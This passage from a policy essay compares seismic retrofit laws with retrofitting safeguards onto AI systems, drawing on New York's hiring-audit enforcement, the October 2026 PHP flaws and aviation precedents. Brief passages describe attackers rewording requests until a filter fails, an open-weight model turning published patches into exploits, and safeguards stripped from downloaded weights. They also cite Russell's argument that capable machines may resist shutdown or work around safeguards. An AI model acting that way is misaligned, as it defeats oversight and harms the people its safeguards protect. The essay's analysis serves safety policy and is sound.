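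Employers also have good reason not to publish their audits. The highest fine is $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit showing unequal results could help someone bring a more expensive discrimination case. Nearly all the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean that most of the tools are fair, or that employers with worse results didn't post them.

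The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations. Complaints are poorly suited to policing hiring software, because a candidate whom a program rejects may never learn that it was involved. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller published an audit of the first two years of enforcement and called the system "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the audit, which found that 75 percent of the auditors' calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring software never reached the responsible department.

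The department had also checked the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department had a workbook for such checks but hadn't used it. It had also arranged for technical help from the city's technology office but, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), didn't consistently ask for it when deciding whether a tool was covered.

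The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff, and interview employers or watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Demonstrations are the most useful of these, because an inspector who watches a recruiter work can see how much the recruiter relies on the tool's score.

The department has become more active since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is among his early priorities, and the law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees. More staff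 should help, but employers will still decide whether their own tools are covered unless the rules change.

The city has a similar problem with its own software. In August, City & State (2026) reported on another state audit, of the city government's use of AI. The auditors raised the issue that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools. The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools.

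Other states impose different duties. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated an employer's use of AI as a civil rights violation if it has a discriminatory effect, regardless of the employer's paperwork. It also requires employers to notify employees. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of audits, but lets a court consider an employer's bias testing as evidence in a discrimination case. Employers therefore have a reason to test that New York's law doesn't give them, since a good test may help their defense. Illinois probably offers the most protection on paper, but an employee who suspects discrimination will still need evidence about how the software works.

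### Work that meets the wrong standard

Owners can comply fully with a weak order and still leave the danger in place. Bakersfield required only anchors for the walls and parapets of its 190 brick buildings. Owners of 122 complied, but the state commission credited the city with a rate of 19 percent because it counted only the six buildings that met the state's model code and the 30 that owners had demolished. In Alameda, 59 of 74 buildings complied with a similar local programme, but the commission's figure was 7 percent.

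The statewide total needs the same caution. Owners strengthened 70 percent of the buildings under mandatory programmes, but that includes 18 percentage points where the work met other local standards, and some of that work may fall short of the state code. If a city reported only compliance with its own ordinance, readers would not see any shortfall.

AI fixes need the same kind of outside check, because a deployer can install a filter and report it without ever finding out whether it works in its pipeline. The check should measure the harm that led to the order. If a regulator ordered the housing office to reduce wrong refusals, the check should count wrong refusals, since an invoice for new software would show only that the office had spent money.

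### Remedies that someone has tried

Five problems recur in these cases, and for each of them a government has tried a remedy:

| Problem | Example | Remedy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enforces the rule | California's warning signs | Berkeley required signs itself and mailed them to owners | 37 signs, with fewer than 50 buildings left to strengthen |
| Relabelling to escape the rule | Federal AI uses that lost their high-impact label | In Los Angeles, the building department decides whether a concrete building is covered | Owners can't exempt themselves |
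| Paper compliance | New York's hiring audits | The state comptroller repeated the city's checks | At least 17 possible problems instead of one |
| Endless extensions | California's hospitals | Berkeley allowed three hardship extensions of six months | Three buildings left by 2025 |
| A fix nobody has verified | Wall anchors in Bakersfield | The state measured the work against its own code | A rate of 19 percent |

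The last remedy is incomplete, because the commission could report that Bakersfield's buildings fell short but couldn't order their owners to do more. The comptroller in New York is in much the same position. An outside auditor is most useful when another body has to act on the findings.

Having officials decide which systems are covered also takes staff. Los Angeles has about 1,200 concrete buildings, while a city could have many thousands of employers using hiring software. A regulator could let deployers classify their own systems, require a short public reason for each exemption claimed, and then check a random sample. It should first check systems that lost a high-risk label shortly before a deadline.

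### Inspecting the housing office

Suppose a regulator orders the housing office to make the changes in its safety case, which cost €14,000 a year, and fines offices that don't. If it inspects one office in 50 each year, an office that considers only money won't comply unless the fine is above €700,000 (50 × €14,000). If its inspectors find only one problem in 17, as New York's department did, the fine would have to be nearly €12 million. If it inspected one office in five and found the problem every time, a fine just above €70,000 would be enough. A regulator with a limited budget should therefore spend it on competent inspections before asking lawmakers for larger fines.

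Fines are a poor tool against a public office because the money comes from the budget that serves applicants. An order to switch off the clerk's script would work better. The office would go back to completing forms by hand, and applicants would wait longer but still get decisions. Building owners in Long Beach took the city's deadlines seriously because they had seen it demolish buildings. Few people would believe a threat to switch off a system that nobody can do without, so the regulator should ask early for proof that the manual method still works.

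The inspector can pick 20 refusals at random from the mail log and reread the applicants' papers, which takes less than a day at 20 minutes each. If caseworkers approved one refusal in ten without checking it properly, the sample has an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.9^20) of including at least one of those. The inspector can also ask a technician to try sending an unapproved refusal to a test address.

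If the office asks for more time because it can't hire enough caseworkers, the regulator could grant a six-month extension, with Berkeley's limit of three, on condition that the system sends no refusals in the meantime. That way, applicants would not bear the risk of the delay.

Before leaving, the inspector should call the office's public number and ask how to appeal a refusal. The New York auditors learned a lot from such calls.

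## Where the comparison with buildings fails

An inspector who tests the housing office's pipeline in March can't assume that it will work the same way in June, whereas a brick wall that was well anchored in March almost certainly still will be. This is one of several differences between AI systems and buildings, some of which make a retrofit harder and others easier.

### Attackers and users adapt

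Unlike an earthquake, an attacker searches for the weak points that a retrofit leaves. If a filter misses 5 percent of harmful requests, someone who tries 50 wordings of the same request has a 92 percent chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95^50), assuming the attempts are independent. Similar wordings tend to fail together, which lowers that figure. But an attacker who studies each refusal can improve the next attempt, and can tell other people what worked.

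Ordinary users adapt too, usually without meaning harm. The housing office planned a keyword search that alerts a clerk when an applicant's papers contain words such as "stairs". Once local advice centres notice that these applications get a second look, they may tell everyone to mention stairs. The clerks would then get so many alerts that they might start dismissing them unread.

This makes AI harder to retrofit, because somebody has to keep testing a safeguard after installing it. It matters much less for faults that nobody is trying to exploit, such as an applicant's doctor's note missing from the summary. The comparison with buildings works fairly well for errors like that.

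### The PHP patches of October 2026

Publishing a software flaw can prompt an attack, whereas publishing a list of weak buildings may frighten tenants but doesn't make an earthquake more likely. The developers of PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, faced this problem in October 2026. PHP is ordinary software, although AI tools helped find its flaws. A provider repairing a widely used AI system could face a similar race to fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

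Two flaws in PHP let strangers run their own code on other people's servers. In the main one, a request that reached its memory limit at a particular moment could leave half-finished data, which PHP later treated as valid. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed the first signs in 2024. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing programs or forcing changes to many add-ons. Nobody knew how to exploit the flaw, and the small team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree which drawback to accept. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

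On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI separately reported the same underlying fault, and Calif had a working attack. The developers then spent ten weeks preparing a fix and arranging for the largest web hosts to get it before the public announcement.

The plan failed in the last two days. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The foundation also says that Chainguard, a software company with advance access to the fix, released it early, which let attackers study it while most users were still waiting. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks even earlier, to 17 October, four days before the official release, and reports mass activity soon after the release.

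The outcome was better than many people had feared. The US cybersecurity agency confirmed that attackers had used the flaws, but *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) reported on 27 October that the expected mass break-ins had apparently not happened. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) credits the early work with web hosts, and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

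Many owners of PHP servers had the same problems as owners of old buildings. Some spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig cites a scan that found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15 percent, ran versions too old to receive the fix. Cisco researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix.

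Another serious PHP flaw became public two days after the October release. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that the developers were still preparing the fix four weeks later.

A published fix can help attackers because it shows them where the flaw was. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, using Firefox security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. For six Firefox releases, the model turned such fixes into working attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

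Until a fix is available, a public AI inventory should therefore leave out flaws that an attacker could exploit. Once there is a fix, deployers may have only days to install it, so the deadlines in retrofit laws are too long for this kind of flaw. The secrecy also needs an end date, since the PHP flaw went unfixed for about two years while few people knew about it. This reason for secrecy doesn't apply to a summariser that omits medical needs, and applicants can protect themselves only if they know about the omission.

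### Copies without an owner

A city can usually find out who owns a weak building and, as in Long Beach, demolish it if the owner refuses to act, but no regulator can track down and delete every copy of a model whose weights are public.

Such copies matter partly because the best of them are only months behind the best models that companies keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on 3 December 2026 using a general index of ability. The best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

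The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 as the best downloadable model. But GLM-5.3 produced the Firefox attacks, so a lag of half a year is not much protection.

The EU allowed four months for adding marking to output. If a regulator allowed the same time for adding a safeguard to the leading closed models, people might be able to download a model of similar ability before the deadline and remove any safeguards it had. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so a company that finds a danger while testing privately may have more time before a similar model can be downloaded.

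This is probably the main reason AI is harder to retrofit than buildings. Regulators can still require organisations to answer for any downloaded model they use. If the housing office ran such a model itself, it would be responsible for the model, whoever had trained it. For everyone else's copies, the practical course is to strengthen whatever those copies might attack, as the PHP developers did.

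That work is already under strain. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes October's wave of disclosures as the moment when AI's cyber risks began to materialise. He sees the heavy workload of emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. He may be right for a month or two, but this defence is unlikely to last if it depends on exhausted people.

### A safeguard can be left behind

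Wall anchors protect whoever is inside a building, whether it contains a shop or a school, but an AI safeguard may cover only one use of a system. Suppose the housing office's caseworkers begin using the summariser for eviction appeals as well. The mail system holds only refusals of housing for a caseworker's approval, so eviction letters go out without it. The retrofit no longer covers everyone the summaries affect, even though nobody has installed or altered any software.

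A building's use can change too, but neighbours and officials can see new occupants move in. A change in the use of AI may leave no trace outside the office, which makes a retrofit harder. As a simple precaution, the office could give each use its own access key to the summariser and refuse a key to any project that has not been through its safety review.

### No agreed margin of safety

A wall that can take a sideways force of 20 percent of the building's weight has a margin of two if the design earthquake would apply 10 percent. No comparable figure exists for an AI system. A summariser that made no mistakes on 200 typed letters may fail on nearly every handwritten one, and its perfect score doesn't measure how close it is to failing.

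Margins for buildings are less certain than this simple division suggests. *Mandatory Seismic Retrofit Ordinance Review* (Dal Pino, 2025), a structural engineer's account of Californian ordinances, argues that every structure is to some degree a prototype. The force levels in the ordinances therefore work well for some buildings and poorly for others.

The housing office could measure a margin for one condition at a time. It could give the summariser longer and longer files until the summaries start to omit medical needs. If this happens at 60 pages and the longest real file has 30, the office has a margin of two for length. It would have to repeat the test for bad scans, other languages and unusual handwriting, and it can't list every condition that matters. AI is harder to retrofit than a building in this respect, but the office would learn more from these partial margins than from an average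 error rate.

### The same flaw everywhere at once

Suppose 1,000 housing offices each use a different summariser, and each summariser has an independent 1 percent chance of a serious failure in any year. About ten offices a year will have a failure, and the number will rarely exceed 20. If all the offices share one summariser with the same 1 percent chance, all 1,000 will have a failure in about one year out of 100, and none will in the other years. The average is ten a year in both cases, but a regulator would have to handle them differently.

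Earthquakes fall between independent failures and failures that happen everywhere at once. One earthquake shakes a whole city, so its buildings don't fail independently, but builders and rescue crews can come from places it didn't damage. If 1,000 offices lose their AI summariser on the same morning, none of them will have spare clerks to help the others.

Sharing a model makes a crisis harder to manage, but it also makes rare faults easier to find and to correct for everyone, provided that offices report them. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, an office with 1,000 applications a year will see it about once a decade and will probably dismiss it as a fluke. Together, 1,000 such offices sharing a model will see it about 100 times a year. If they report mistakes to one place, somebody could spot the pattern within weeks.

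### What is easier with AI

Researchers learned how one kind of retrofit can fail only by shaking a full-size building until it collapsed. The housing office can copy its script, prompts and scoring model, disconnect the copy from the mail system, and make it fail any number of times. It can't copy a supplier's hosted model, but it can send that model test files. The copy doesn't include the caseworkers, so the office still has to test whether they catch mistakes.

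Another advantage, limited to hosted models, is that the provider can update them centrally. This avoids the slowest stage of the PHP repair, in which the operators of millions of servers each had to install the fix. If a provider can't fix its model, a customer can often switch to another within weeks.

AI can also help to find faults. In the PHP case, AI tools showed that a theoretical worry from 2024 was a real danger, but they also created a lot of extra work. The PHP Foundation says its security team published 15 flaws between 1 July and 21 October, and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort these reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every fix.

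If finding flaws becomes easier but fixing them still takes skilled people, known but unfixed flaws will accumulate. This is dangerous if attackers have the same tools for finding them. Governments that want AI to make retrofits easier should therefore fund people to fix flaws as well as tools to find them. Whittaker describes open-source projects like PHP as massively underfunded, even though large technology companies depend on them.

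### Three closer precedents

Aircraft regulators deal with known faults in many identical products, much like a flaw in a shared model. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which tells operators what to inspect, repair or restrict. Nobody may fly an affected aircraft without complying. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft in March 2019. A directive in November 2020 required new flight-control software, among other changes, before the aircraft could return to service.

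An FAA directive is a better model than a retrofit ordinance for fixing a known fault. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) placed the FAA in the top 5 percent of US agencies on a combined score for features relevant to AI regulation, such as how much risk assessment its rules require. They warn that a high score isn't an endorsement. The FAA also has advantages that AI regulators lack, including approved designs, an aircraft register and maintenance records.

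The year-2000 repairs are a closer match for a pipeline that grew by accident. Programmers had saved space by storing years as two digits, so a program might read 2000 as 1900. Organisations had to search through old code, often without documents or the people who had written it, and check that connected systems could still interpret each other's dates. Some rewrote every date with four digits. Others used a cheaper method called windowing, in which the program reads low numbers as years in the 2000s and high ones as years in the 1900s. A program that placed only 00 to 19 in the 2000s could fail again in 2020 by reading it as 1920.

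No legislature could extend that deadline, which helped focus effort, and programmers knew exactly what a correct date looked like. The housing office has neither advantage, because its errors happen every week and two clerks may disagree about what a summary should include.

The move to quantum-resistant encryption is a useful precedent for preparing for a threat when no one knows when it will arrive. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects today's messages. An attacker can record those messages now and decrypt them later, so delay can do harm even before such a computer exists. In 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to find the systems they need to change and make a plan by 2028, change the most important ones by 2031, and finish by 2035.

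A replacement can also turn out to be weak. In 2022, researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, one of the candidate methods, in about an hour. Security specialists therefore advise organisations to build systems that let them easily swap encryption methods. The housing office could make its summariser easier to swap too, for instance by having the clerk's script check for a missing "Medical needs" heading instead of leaving the field blank. But no standard for a safe summariser is as settled as the published standards that organisations can follow when they change their encryption.

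A regulator could apply these precedents to different parts of the work, issuing directives for known faults in shared models and setting phased deadlines for the slower job of finding and repairing pipelines.

### Building codes for software

California began licensing civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, an essay by a software engineer, argues that people who write dangerous code should be similarly accountable. It also lists reasons the civil engineering model fits software badly. Software has no physical location, its design changes constantly, and many projects have no clear owner. An executive can overrule an engineer who objects. Many of the roughly two million software engineers in the United States are self-taught.

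These objections are strong against licensing everyone who writes software, but weaker against requiring deployers to retrofit their systems. The housing office has an address, a budget and managers, no matter where its suppliers wrote their code. The essay's best proposal is to give every project a single owner who can veto unsafe decisions. At the housing office, that person would have to be responsible for the whole pipeline, because each of the three projects already has a manager.

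Some older safety laws were too specific, and others were too vague. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle, and limited its speed to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Lawmakers wrote the limits for steam engines weighing up to 14 tons, but they later applied to lighter motor cars too, until Parliament raised them in 1896. The US Steamboat Act of 1838 was too vague. It required inspectors to check that boilers were safe but didn't define "safe", and boilers kept exploding. Congress added a specific pressure test in 1852.

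Dal Pino also considers building codes backward-looking, and would rather set a performance goal for a building and then work out the design. This seems the right approach for AI too, since a limit on wrong refusals would leave the housing office free to choose its safeguards. If the British law had set a stopping distance instead of requiring a flag, it might have suited the cars of the 1890s.

### Can safety be added at all?

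Some researchers doubt that adding protection to a finished system is the right approach. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that the usual way of designing AI is the problem. Engineers give a machine a fixed objective, and a capable enough machine will pursue it even if it leaves out something people care about. The machine may also resist being switched off, since that would stop it from achieving the objective. Russell would instead build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to accept correction. On this view, adding a filter to a badly designed machine does not remove the cause of the danger.

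Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its operators and managers, so making each part reliable isn't enough to make the system safe. Early design decisions determine which hazards exist, and protection that engineers add later tends to cost more and work less well. The housing office fits her account closely, because its worst errors arise in the connections between components.

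The experiments on built-in safety give this side some support, since protection built in during early training often survived later changes better. But the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that Leveson investigated with Clark Turner, is evidence for both sides. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. The manufacturer had reused software from an earlier model but left out that model's separate hardware interlocks, which had prevented a similar software fault from hurting anyone. This was a design failure, as Leveson argues, but the remedy included retrofitting independent hardware protection to machines already in hospitals.

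The main argument for retrofitting is that people are already using these systems. About 90 of the housing office's 1,000 yearly applications go wrong. If a complete redesign would end all the errors but takes three years, about 270 applications will go wrong before it is ready. A retrofit that prevents half of those errors would spare about 135 applicants.

Supporters of redesign can fairly reply that an office may never replace a tolerable system. With the retrofit in place, the office has 45 faulty cases a year, or 270 over six years. If the retrofit makes the office put off the redesign by more than three years, applicants end up worse off than if the office had simply waited for the redesign. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a retrofit delays the redesign, which a regulator can influence by approving the retrofit only until a fixed date.

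How well the comparison holds also depends on the kind of AI system. The housing office's scoring model can't look for a way around the hold on refusals. A highly capable agent might, and its safeguards would then face something more like an attacker than an earthquake. Russell's argument is strongest for such agents, and an operator who can't show that the safeguards would hold should switch the agent off until a safer design is ready.
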